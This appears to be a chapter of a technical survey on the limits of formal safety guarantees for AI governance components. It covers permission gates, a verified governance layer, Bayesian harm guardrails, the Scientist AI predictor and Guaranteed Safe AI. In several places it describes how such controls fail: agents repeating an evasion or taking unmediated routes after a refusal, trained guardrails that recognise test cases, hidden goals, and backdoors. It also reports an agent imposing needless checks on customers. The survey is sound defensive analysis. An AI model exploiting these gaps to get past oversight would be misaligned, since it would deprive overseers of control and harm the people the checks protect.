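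The third assumption is the most important for learned components. Guda and colleagues state that the theorem certifies "consistency with the oracles, not the correctness of the oracles themselves". Suppose 10,000 cases contain personal information and the classifier misses it in 1% of them. About 100 cases will send personal information to the language model, and the gate will mark them all as COMPLETE because it relies on the classifier's answer. The theorem still holds, because it does not involve the classifier's error rate.

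A similar problem arose in their deployment when the compliance team removed an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but a reviewer had not yet approved the new document. The agent kept using the old policy and imposed unnecessary checks on customers. Internal audit found the error, which the system's own monitoring had missed. If the policy store still listed the old version as approved and in force, the gate would have certified those cases too. Guda and colleagues propose sending cases to a person whenever a newer policy is waiting for approval.

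Even if all five assumptions hold, a complete log can record a wrong decision. An agent can use a permitted tool for a bad purpose without breaking any condition. An attacker can also put a false value in a field that the system extracts from a document. If the decision follows the policy for that value, the log is consistent and the audit finds nothing wrong. A permission check at execution time has the same limitation, because a permitted call can rest on a false belief.

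### A verified model and the code that runs

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) contains the most extensive machine-checked proofs of this kind. It covers Mashin, a commercial system for running AI workflows, and has 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Its safety theorem applies to every program the formal model can express, including programs that run forever.

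In the model, a program cannot act on the outside world directly. It issues requests to a governance layer, which runs four checks before carrying out each request and then records the result in three steps. If a check fails, the program loops forever without taking the action. McCann defines safety using a flag that starts as false and becomes true when a governance check occurs. An outside action is allowed only while the flag is true. The safety theorem states that every program run through the governance layer meets this definition.

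The safety definition allows outside actions even after a refusal, because the flag becomes true after any check and never returns to false. A program that ran one check, received a refusal and then took a thousand outside actions would still count as safe. The governance layer in the model checks every request and stops after a refusal, and another theorem shows that a denied request causes no outside action. But a developer who tested a different system only against the safety definition could fail to notice that it acts after a refusal.

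The proofs also assume that the running software behaves like the model. To test this, McCann wrote a detailed specification of the software's permission decisions, translated it into a 148-line reference program, and compared the program's decisions with the real system's on random inputs. The 188th input revealed a permission-handling bug that ordinary unit tests had missed. The proofs about the abstract model were correct despite the bug.

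After the fix, tests of seven properties on 10,000 random inputs each found no disagreements. For any one property, this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.03% on inputs of the same kind. A bug that affected one input in a million would go undetected in 10,000 tests 99% of the time.

McCann reduces the gap further by generating the part of the software that makes governance decisions directly from the verified Rocq code. This removes errors from rewriting the code by hand, but the rest of the system must still send every request to that part and obey its answer. McCann compares the testing method with the one used for seL4, an operating-system kernel, but seL4's developers also proved that its C code implements the specification.

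## A Bayesian guardrail: safe in the limit or safe at every training step

Proof-carrying contracts need a model that lists every state a tool could cause, but nobody can write such a list for most actions in the open world. A guardrail can instead estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. Scientist AI, a design led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes this approach. Its central part is a predictor, a model that answers questions about the world with probabilities and is meant to have no goals of its own.

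### The harm bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee acts only when its most pessimistic member puts the risk within a set limit, the true risk can't exceed that limit. But a large committee will include someone who thinks everything is dangerous, so the guardrail has to ignore members whose theories fit the data badly.

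Bayes' rule measures the fit. Each theory starts with a prior probability. Each observation multiplies that number by the probability the theory gave to what happened, and rescaling makes the total 1 again. The result is the theory's posterior probability. For example, a gate might hold three theories about a clean-up script:

| Theory | Chance that a run destroys data | Prior | Posterior after 10 harmless runs |
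|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 60% | 69.9% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 28.8% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 1.3% |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 0.9%, so a gate with a 5% limit on this average would allow the script, even though the risk is 20% if C is true.

The cautious guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk is no higher than this estimate at every time and for every action.

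To cover all three theories with δ = 5%, α must be below 5% × 10% = 0.5%. Theory C's share is still 1.3%, above this limit, so the estimate is 20% and the gate blocks the script. After 15 harmless runs, C's share falls to 0.43% and the estimate drops to 2%. If C is true, the chance of 15 harmless runs in a row is 3.5%, within the 5% that the theorem allows.

The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. If that theory generates the data, this quantity does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its initial value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory always stays above δ times its prior.

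This guarantee doesn't need stationarity and holds from the first observation. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed distribution. In that setting, the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted risk eventually gives a safe upper limit on risk, but the theorem doesn't bound how many observations this takes.

Neither result specifies where the harmless runs come from. A gate that blocks the script gets no new evidence from running it, so the evidence has to come from logs, simulations or a mentor. Using these sources avoids the dangerous exploration that Q-learning requires, but an overcautious gate may stay that way.

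### The true theory needs a place on the list

The bound assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has a positive prior. Each theory must also assign a probability to harm, and the guardrail must compute the posterior exactly.

An example adapted from Bengio and colleagues shows what can happen when the first assumption fails. Suppose an action is harmful half the time, but the guardrail includes only two theories, which put the risk at 10% and 90%. Each has a prior of 50%, which leaves the correct theory with a prior of zero. Every harmless outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% theory by 9, and every harmful one divides them by 9. After 55 harmless outcomes and 45 harmful ones, which is an ordinary result when the true risk is 50%, the odds in favour of the 10% theory are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. A guardrail with a 20% risk limit would then allow the action.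 More data doesn't help, because the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one theory to near-certainty in the other.

The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this makes the guarantee nearly circular, because in an open-ended domain, checking that the list contains the truth amounts to checking that the system's world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem. That seems a little too strong. A designer doesn't have to know which theory is true, and could start from a very broad list, such as all computer programs that output probabilities, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length.

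A broader list of theories makes the assumption easier to believe but the guardrail harder to use. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰, and α must be even smaller. The guardrail must then take into account an enormous number of unlikely theories, including some that predict harm from everything.

Even when the list of theories includes the true one, the meaning of the harm labels remains ambiguous. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α is likely to keep both on the list until the first recording failure. The guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

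### An experiment with exploding rewards

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game where an agent chooses among 10 actions for up to 25 steps. Ten unknown yes-or-no weights determine the average rewards, which gives 1,024 possible theories with equal priors. If a reward exceeds a limit, an explosion ends the game, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety.

With 1,024 theories and δ = 5%, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, they did about as well as the simple average over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

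High values of α also made the guardrail look more cautious than it was. Across all actions it usually overestimated the risk, but it usually underestimated the risk of the actions that mattered most, those with a true risk of 50%.

The limit also applies to each action separately. With a 10% limit, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

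### How Scientist AI would learn and withhold

In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, used *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* to announce a longer safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio led the team behind the paper. In an interview with Wiblin recorded that April for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he summarised the idea as getting safety by building honesty into AI.

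The predictor learns to approximate the posterior over a huge collection of statements, given a fixed dataset. Before training, a step called contextualisation sorts the data into facts and communication acts. A verified measurement goes in as a fact. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat goes in as "this source claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat", and the predictor must separately estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say, including statements they make in pursuit of their own goals.

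The paper gives only requirements for contextualisation. Every record must belong to one of the two categories, and each communication act must carry its source, venue and date. The LawZero team does not provide a program that would meet these requirements for the web, or say how many sorting errors the guarantees can tolerate. The team expects errors to be rare and recommends quality checks, as well as greater uncertainty where errors are likely.

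A surrounding program, the scaffold, controls how the predictions are used. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the guardrail queries the predictor for the probability of a harmful event H, chosen by the designers, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 1% to 2% raises them by 0.70, and going from 0.001% to 0.002% raises them by 0.69, so when H is rare, the guardrail's decision depends mostly on the ratio of the two probabilities.

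If harm is already fairly likely, the same trigger allows a large increase. With a trigger of 0.5, an answer could raise the risk from 1% to just over 1.6%, or from 20% to 29%. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. The LawZero team says that contexts where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

### Two guarantees for one guardrail

Both of the paper's safety results concern a whole deployment. They compare the log-odds of H when the guarded predictor is in use with the log-odds when it never answers. Both probabilities come from the ideal posterior. The predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it raises the log-odds by more than a limit A.

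Appendix A gives the limit result. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so the guarded system's behaviour approaches that of a system whose guardrail uses the ideal posterior. If that ideal system would stay within A, the real one does so in the limit.

This argument assumes convergence, which in ESAI was the conclusion of a theorem. The assumption covers only typical queries, so the predictor can still be badly wrong on rare ones. The last step of the argument also needs a margin that the appendix leaves out. If releasing an answer raises the log-odds by exactly the trigger, the ideal guardrail withholds it, but a predictor whose estimate is even slightly too low releases it.

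The other premise, that the ideal system stays within A, doesn't follow from the guardrail's rule. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.4, just under a trigger of 0.5. If the increases add up, they raise a 1% risk to about 36%. The LawZero team acknowledge this and say a real deployment would need a rule connecting the limit for each answer to the limit for the whole run.

Like the argument that value learners are safe asymptotically, the limit result gives no date by which the system becomes safe. A predictor might pass through dangerous versions on its way to the posterior, and a developer might deploy one of them. Theorem 5.26 addresses this:

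P(the predictor at training step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The LawZero team groups all possible predictors into bands by their loss to define the two quantities on the right. The loss is the training score that measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior's.

- **R_shell** describes predictors before training, when their parameters are random. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band.
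- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

Suppose that in each band, at most one in a billion random predictors is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common within the band. The theorem then bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor at one in a million. This bound holds however training moves predictors between bands, because if the dangerous share is at most one in a million in each band, it is also at most one in a million in any mixture of bands. The proof therefore doesn't need to assume that training converges.

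The premise about C_bad, Requirement 5.23, is that training must not greatly enrich the dangerous group. As written, it requires only that C_bad be finite. With finitely many bands, a finite value always exists, namely 1 divided by the smallest non-zero share of dangerous predictors in any band. But with that value, C_bad × R_shell is at least 1 and the theorem rules nothing out. Safety depends on C_bad being small compared with 1/R_shell.

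The guarantee for "every training step" applies to each step separately. If the theorem bounds the chance of a dangerous version at one in a million per step, a run of a million steps could still be almost certain to contain one. This matters if the developer deploys several versions, but not if it deploys a single version chosen in advance.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The LawZero team argue for a small R_shell on the grounds that a predictor could cause harms such as an AI escaping human oversight only by making many errors that fit together. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users to cause them serious harm. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

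The LawZero team call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number depends almost entirely on independence. For example, if 1% of the predictors in a band wrongly treated growing dependence on a chatbot as harmless, and that one mistake caused all 10,000 errors, the dangerous share would be 1%. Errors with a common cause are likely because neural networks use the same weights for many questions.

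Some harms need only one error, as when the guardrail wrongly allows an agent to delete the only copy of somebody's work. The rarity argument explicitly concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it gives little assurance about such deletions.

Appendix B gives a more careful, geometric version. Suppose a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and danger requires at least 5% of their squared size to fall in 100 particular dimensions. On average 1% would fall there, and by the appendix's formula the chance of 5% or more is at most about 10⁻⁹⁰. The bound weakens if many different error patterns would cause the harm, or if random networks already tend towards those patterns. The LawZero team also warn that harmful errors can become far less rare if the loss barely penalises them.

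Even if dangerous predictors are rare among random ones, training could select for them. To keep C_bad small, the design forbids any training signal based on what happens after deployment. A developer would break this rule by comparing saved versions and keeping the one whose answers led to the fewest complaints, or the one that had caused the least harm. The predictor may still predict consequences, and the guardrail depends on those predictions.

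The paper also states this rule as a symmetry requirement that training must not distinguish between futures that are equally likely under the prior. In its example, a number moves left or right one step at a time, partly in response to a published forecast. A fully symmetric predictor can't steer the number towards +5, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on the outcome of the hidden goal.

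### Hidden goals and self-fulfilling forecasts

A common objection is that a capable model may develop goals even if nobody rewards them. Bengio replies in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. This argument concerns R_shell. It doesn't establish how strongly training might favour those predictors, so the theorem also needs C_bad.

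"ELK" in the talk's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it represents internally. A predictor might represent a hazard in its network and still give a low estimate of harm. The LawZero design has the predictor explain its answers in ordinary-language statements. It assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer, so an explanation that doesn't support the answer should raise the loss. The LawZero team say this only partly solves the problem. Their answer to hidden knowledge that never reaches the explanations depends on the claim that coordinated errors are rare.

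Forecasts can also cause what they predict. If a trusted system announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast accurate. An announcement of 5% might be equally accurate. The LawZero design requires an answer that the predictor would still give after accounting for the announcement's effect, and both numbers meet this requirement. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) calls the requirement weak for that reason, and proposes that the system report a set of values instead of one.

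In the LawZero design, the scaffold chooses between such answers using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as lower predicted harm. The predictor therefore does not determine which self-fulfilling prediction comes true. But whoever writes the criteria decides whether the bank survives, and no theorem in the paper covers that decision.

### Checking the requirement on a real training run

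The LawZero team says that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice, and proposes tests that could prove a claimed value wrong. Researchers could train many predictors, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. If they found many at the loss levels where training tends to end up, the claim that dangerous predictors are rare there would fail.

Finding no dangerous predictor would show much less. Ten independent training runs without one are consistent with a true rate of up to 26%, and even ten runs of a large model would be expensive. The definition of danger also refers to the ideal posterior, which nobody can compute, so testers would have to use a substitute.

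Estimating R_shell is harder still, because it describes random predictors that happen to have a low loss. A predictor that guesses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions has a chance below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of getting at least 900 right, so no feasible amount of random sampling would produce an example. The LawZero team suggest using methods from statistical physics to explore such rare regions, but they accept that this kind of sampling alone cannot certify that R_shell is small.

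For C_bad they suggest a more practical test. Researchers could check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as gradient size, helps identify the dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. If it does, training might favour dangerous predictors by accident. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that C_bad is small, though only for the substitute definition of danger and the features the researchers examined.

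### Safe according to the posterior

The LawZero guarantees cover harm caused by the predictor's misalignment. They exclude errors caused by too little data or computation, human misuse, and hazards that even the ideal posterior does not identify. They also assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the dataset.

The exclusion of unrecognised hazards matters because the theorem defines danger using the ideal posterior. Suppose a chatbot answers that two medicines are safe to combine. The data contain no cases of a harmful interaction, and the posterior gives a 0.1% probability that one exists. If it does, 30% of patients who follow the advice will suffer serious harm, against a background risk of 0.1%. Averaged over the posterior, the risk rises from 0.10% to 0.13% for patients who follow the advice. That is an increase of 0.26 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a trigger of 0.5 releases the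 answer.

If the interaction is real, patients face a 30% risk. The predictor matches the posterior exactly, and it does not qualify as dangerous under the theorem if A is also 0.5 and this is its only answer. Better training wouldn't help, because the predictor already gives the answer it is trained to give.

The cautious guardrail of 2024 could have blocked this answer. With α at 0.05%, it would have kept the theory that the interaction exists and used that theory's 30% as its risk estimate. That guardrail bounds the true risk if the true theory is on its list, whereas the later one compares a predictor with an ideal posterior that can be wrong about the risk. A designer could combine them by running the later guardrail on the most pessimistic plausible theory, but the result would be overcautious, as in the exploding game.

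### An agent around the predictor

Useful systems will often have to act. The scaffold may query an untrusted agent and use the predictor to judge the agent's proposals, so the whole system can be an agent even if the predictor isn't. The LawZero team leave the safety of such systems to future work. Bengio believes the same predictor could become the basis of a capable agent without losing its guarantees, but Theorem 5.26 doesn't prove this.

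An agent may need only one wrong approval to do irreversible damage, which removes the main reason to expect dangerous predictors to be rare. It also chooses the queries. As with the permission gate's verifier, accuracy on typical queries is weak evidence of accuracy on queries that an agent has selected because they pass.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* similarly argues, about an earlier version of the proposal, that keeping the predictor free of an agentic scaffold is a "governance commitment" which no theorem about the training objective can enforce. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component among several. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor can forecast the consequences, while independent verification and operational controls cover the rest of the system. Those controls have to include complete mediation, since the predictor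 can't stop a patch that the agent installs without first submitting it for review.

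## What a safety guarantee for a governance component has to state

Each of the seven cases rests on a theorem, but the theorems differ in what they cover, how long they hold and whether anyone could check their assumptions. The table compares them. Adaptive systems have two rows because the convergence proofs for controllers and the trapping-region theorem have nearly opposite conclusions.

| Case | Proven claim | Period | Main assumptions | Who could check them | Result if they fail |
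|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESAI's memory, with the proof corrected | The memory fluctuates around a fixed table of averages | In the limit | Stationary data; noise uncorrelated between steps | The developer, from logs, once the agent stops learning | The memory follows a moving target; the deployed agent acts the same |
| Adaptive controllers | The tracking error goes to zero | In the limit | No disturbances; no fast dynamics missing from the model | An engineer with the machine, but only for effects that the tests excite | The gains can drift until the machine becomes unstable |
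| Trapping regions | The learned parameters stay in a chosen box | Every step | A noise-free learning rule with a known limit on how fast it varies | The developer, if the rule has a formula | The parameters can leave the box |
| Q-learning | The table of action values becomes correct | In the limit | The agent tries every action for ever and can always return to any state | A domain expert, by looking for irreversible actions | One fatal action ends the run |
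| ACoFi's threshold | Task actions lead to a low learned safety value on at most a set share of steps | Long-run average | The run continues after an error | An engineer, by testing what an error can destroy | The system is lost while the average is still on target |
| Permission gate | The chance that any action exceeds the ceiling is at most the sum of three failure probabilities | A stated number of decisions | A sound verifier; no way round the gate; no forged signatures | Security engineers, who can inspect a fixed program | An agent can repeat one successful evasion |
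| Proof-carrying contracts | The record stays within the contract, and so does the world under two more assumptions | Every instant until the contract closes | Complete tool models; a record that matches the world | The party responsible for each assumption | Real charges can pass the budget |
| Scientist AI's predictor | The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Each training step separately | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training does not favour them | Nobody directly; experiments can only refute a claimed value | The bound becomes uninformative |

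The three convergence claims don't specify when they take effect. Every claim about a definite period has a proof that doesn't require learning to converge. Only the contract case has a conclusion about something people wanted to protect, the money in an account. Assumptions are harder to check when they involve more of what the system has learned. An outside engineer can read the code of a fixed gate, but nobody can count the dangerous predictors among all those with a given loss.

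### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee should be about an event that happens to people or their property, such as the permanent loss of the only copy of somebody's work. If it is about a quantity inside the system instead, harm can occur while the guarantee holds. For example, ACoFi's theorem limits how often the learned safety value is low, but a car can hit an obstacle while that value is high.

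The claim also needs a boundary, a list of the programs, machines and people it covers. If a gate approves a deletion because a backup exists, and a clean-up job removes that backup overnight, the gate has followed its rule but the work is gone. The clean-up job has to be either inside the boundary or covered by a stated assumption about its behaviour.

A safety guarantee has to state both a probability of failure and the period it covers. A gate with a false-allow rate of 0.1% can still let through many harmful requests if it receives enough of them during that period. A guarantee that states only the period suggests that the gate will never fail during it, which no amount of testing can support.

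A guarantee should state the range of inputs it covers, because a measured error rate describes only requests like the ones in the test. Without that range, an operator may rely on the guarantee for a new workload or against an attacker. The guarantee should also state what an attacker can choose and find out, since someone who can query the gate a thousand times before attacking has more options than someone who can only name a directory.

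If the component keeps learning, evidence about its current version may not apply to later versions. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a system called RiskGate whose controller may only tighten the limits on an agent or stop it. The same restriction would help a simpler gate that allows actions with a risk score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold only removes actions from the allowed set, so a false-allow rate established for the starting threshold is an upper limit on the rate at every later threshold. This argument needs no convergence theorem, but the gate may end up blocking everything until a person resets it. The argument also requires the score itself to stay fixed, so it does not fully apply to RiskGate, whose risk estimates change with the agent's recent behaviour.

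Without complete mediation, all these figures describe only the actions that reached the gate. Past use of other routes does not reliably predict the risk, because an agent that the gate refuses may try a route it never needed before.

The guarantee must also cover what happens after a refusal. Marín and Chaudhary prove that RiskGate's controller always has a permitted move because it is always allowed to stop. That doesn't make stopping safe. An agent that halts after deleting an old file but before writing the new one leaves neither version.

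Finally, each assumption needs its own evidence, and readers need to know how strong that evidence is. Marín and Chaudhary say that the permitted move exists by construction, but they call it a conjecture that their three categories of unobserved risk cover the documented failures of AI agents. They call it an untested hypothesis that the system can stay within its limits without ever having to stop, and they leave all quantitative evaluation to later work. Without such labels, an operator could mistake the hypothesis for part of the theorem.

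### A guarantee for the deletion gate

The gate from the opening example approved all 10,000 deletion requests it received, about 200 of which were harmful. Suppose its developer replaces it with a learned gate that examines the directory and its backups, and the new gate blocks all 3,000 harmful requests in a test. The operator could then write the following guarantee.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
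|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agent permanently deletes the only copy of somebody's work | An attempt to restore the files after each test |
| Boundary | The gate, the agent's machine and the backup service, including its clean-up jobs | A list of every program that can delete files or backups |
| Period and probability | Over 10,000 requests, the chance of any such loss is at most 0.2 plus the chance of a bypass | 3,000 independent harmful test cases with no false allows |
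| Inputs and attackers | Ordinary requests, on average 2% harmful; nobody designs requests to beat the gate | A sample of past requests, and monitoring for changes |
| Learning | The gate's weights and threshold stay fixed; a new version needs new tests | A check that the installed version is the tested one |
| Complete mediation | Only the gate's own account can delete files | A review of system permissions, and attempts to get round them |
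| Fallback | A blocked directory stays where it is until a person decides | Enough disk space for everything the gate might block |

The figure of 0.2 comes from two steps. If the true false-allow rate were 0.001, the chance of seeing no false allows in 3,000 tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test run with no false allows therefore gives the operator 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.001. If that bound holds in service, the chance of at least one false allow among 200 harmful requests is at most 200 × 0.001 = 0.2.

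A guarantee that allows a one-in-five chance of losing somebody's work is weak. Reducing that chance to one in 100 requires a false-allow rate of at most 0.00005, which takes about 60,000 tests with no failures to support. If one test fails, the operator needs about 95,000 tests in total to support the same rate.

The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 cases are 30 scripts with 100 different directory names each, the gate may treat all 100 variants of a script alike. The evidence could then amount to 30 trials, for which the upper bound is 9.5%, or about 19 false allows among 200 harmful requests. *Verification of the learned model*, machine learning assurance guidance from the University of York, requires test data that the developer did not use for learning. A developer who repairs the gate after each failure and reruns the same cases breaks this rule, because the repairs are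 fitted to those cases.

Changes in the workload can also make the guarantee uninformative. If the share of harmful requests rises from 2% to 10%, the gate receives 1,000 of them, and the bound rises to 1.

The measured false-allow rate doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the requests. Suppose the gate always allows one kind of harmful request, which makes up one in 10,000 of the harmful requests in ordinary use. A random test of 3,000 harmful requests has a 74% chance of including none of that kind. An attacker who discovers it can send only those requests, and the false-allow rate is then 100%. An agent that learns which requests pass can have the same effect, as with the permission gate's verifier.

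Adding a second gate may take less work than running 57,000 more tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes how engineers use fault trees to combine the failure rates of redundant parts. If two gates each miss one harmful request in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss only one in a million. The chance of a loss over the period falls to 0.0002. But two gates that look for backups in the same place will often make the same mistakes. If the second gate also misses a tenth of the harmful requests that the first misses, the chance of a loss is 0.02, so the operator needs evidence of how often both gates miss the same request.

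Since a gate that blocked every request would pass all these tests, the operator should also report how many harmless requests the gate blocks. Even a 5% rate would send about 490 of them to a person.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want whole AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees. Their scheme, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Others can audit this evidence, which can take forms such as a proof or a bound on a probability.

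For the deletion gate, the world model would describe the file system, the backup service and every program that can change either. The specification would limit the probability of losing the only copy of somebody's work to 0.01 over 10,000 requests. The verifier would have to show that the gate meets this limit for every request the model allows, including those an attacker might choose, so tests on ordinary requests would not be enough.

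The case for the scheme rests largely on the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that evaluators studied ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Deploying a system can even make its test results outdated. A self-driving car might drive a million miles safely in trials, but human drivers may then become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

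Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for quantitative engineering but a weaker one for proofs about AI systems. Bridge engineers rely on safety margins for loads they understand fairly well, whereas an AI system may search for conditions that make its safeguards fail.

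The scheme's definition covers both proofs that hold for all inputs and estimated bounds that become correct only as computing power grows. An operator who relies on such an estimate needs to know how far off it could be with the computing power used. Otherwise the estimate has the same weakness as the convergence theorems in the table.

### Validating the world model and the specification

The most serious objection is that the verifier proves safety only inside the world model. Someone still has to show that the model is adequate, and *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the same objection to the list of theories in Scientist AI. People can check a world model only by observing the world, so validating it has the same limits of testing that motivated the proofs.

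Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. This partly addresses the problem of inaccurate models, because a proof can still be valid when the model includes outcomes that would never happen. For example, a model of the backup service could treat any backup more than a day old as missing. The gate would then block some harmless deletions, but the proof would not depend on how long the service actually keeps its backups. The method fails if the modeller overlooks an outcome, such as a fault that makes new backups unreadable.

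The specification raises a similar difficulty because, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept, "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally in general. They suggest defining these terms for particular contexts or using several specifications at once. A gate could allow an action only if every specification permits it, so that one may prohibit a harm that another omits. A safety specification can also prohibit one well-defined loss without describing everything people value, although any harm that nobody listed remains permitted.

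These replies are convincing for payments and file systems, where engineers can list the possible outcomes and check the list against documentation, but much less so for a chatbot that gives health advice, because no comparable list of human reactions exists. The travel contract in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* has all three components in a narrow domain, with tool models as the world model, the contract as the specification and a proof checker as the verifier. Scientist AI is meant for open-ended questions, but its guarantee depends on quantities that nobody can compute.

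*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (February 2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that people can verify. As an agent gathers experience, it would refine a predictive model and build a simplified symbolic version for formal checks. The paper sets out a vision rather than a working system. It cites earlier research in which the error of learned models could be measured, which would help answer the objection about validation.

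However, the error would have to be extremely small. If the model's probabilities for each step are off by at most ε in total, a bound of p on the probability of harm over n steps in the model becomes p + nε in the world. Keeping that bound at 0.01 over 10,000 requests requires an ε of at most one in a million, even if the model predicts no harm.

### Whether training achieves its objective

Training a component to be safe may not remove the need for this work. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training does not reliably produce a model that achieves its stated objective. They call the belief that it does the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Formally, this means the trained model performs as well in real use as the best possible function would.

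Three kinds of error can keep a trained network from matching the best function. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size may be unable to represent that function. Estimation error arises because developers train on a finite sample instead of all the inputs the model will receive in use. Optimisation error arises when training ends before reaching the best parameters for that sample.

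Optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of these errors can be. Stopping training early often improves performance on new data, so a negative optimisation error can cancel some of the estimation error. Their conclusion still holds, because the total can't be negative and will almost never be exactly zero.

A safety guarantee can allow for an imperfect model, but it must limit the kind of error that matters for safety. Suppose the deletion gate makes the wrong decision on 0.1% of all requests, or 10 in 10,000. If all ten errors are false allows, the gate misses 5% of the 200 harmful requests. A guarantee that limits the share of harmful requests missed could therefore fail badly even when the training objective looks excellent.

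The objective may also be wrong. Maier and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for general-purpose systems, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many cases undecided. Even a simple objective can contain a mistake. Marín and Chaudhary say that RiskGate should err towards false alarms rather than missed violations, but the penalties they give for learning its thresholds are 2 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative. If these terms have their usual meanings, blocking an action has the lower expected penalty only when the probability of harm is above two-thirds. A learning rule that converged perfectly on this objective would then be far more permissive than its designers intended.

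The gap between the measured objective and the developer's true goal can grow as optimisation gets stronger. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical results about this gap. Stronger optimisation keeps helping if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme values of the gap. If extreme gaps are more common, high scores increasingly come from the gap, and further optimisation can make the true result worse.

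For instance, a developer might train many candidate guardrails and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has learned to recognise test cases, so it gets a perfect score but allows everything in real use. The chance of finding at least one such candidate is about 1% among 100 candidates and over 99.99% among 100,000. A larger search probably gives a better guardrail at first, but eventually it almost certainly selects a useless one. The developer can't tell how large a search is too large without knowing how common such candidates are.

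Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. The underlying theorems cover specific families of probability distributions, and the claim that general-purpose AI is likely to be in the harmful regime is a judgement. The proposal also doesn't specify where to set the limit, and nobody can tell whether a given margin is large enough without knowing where further optimisation becomes harmful.

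A safety guarantee for a governance component cannot assume that the component does what its developer trained it to do. That claim needs separate evidence from tests or proofs about the finished component.

### What certifiers ask of learned components

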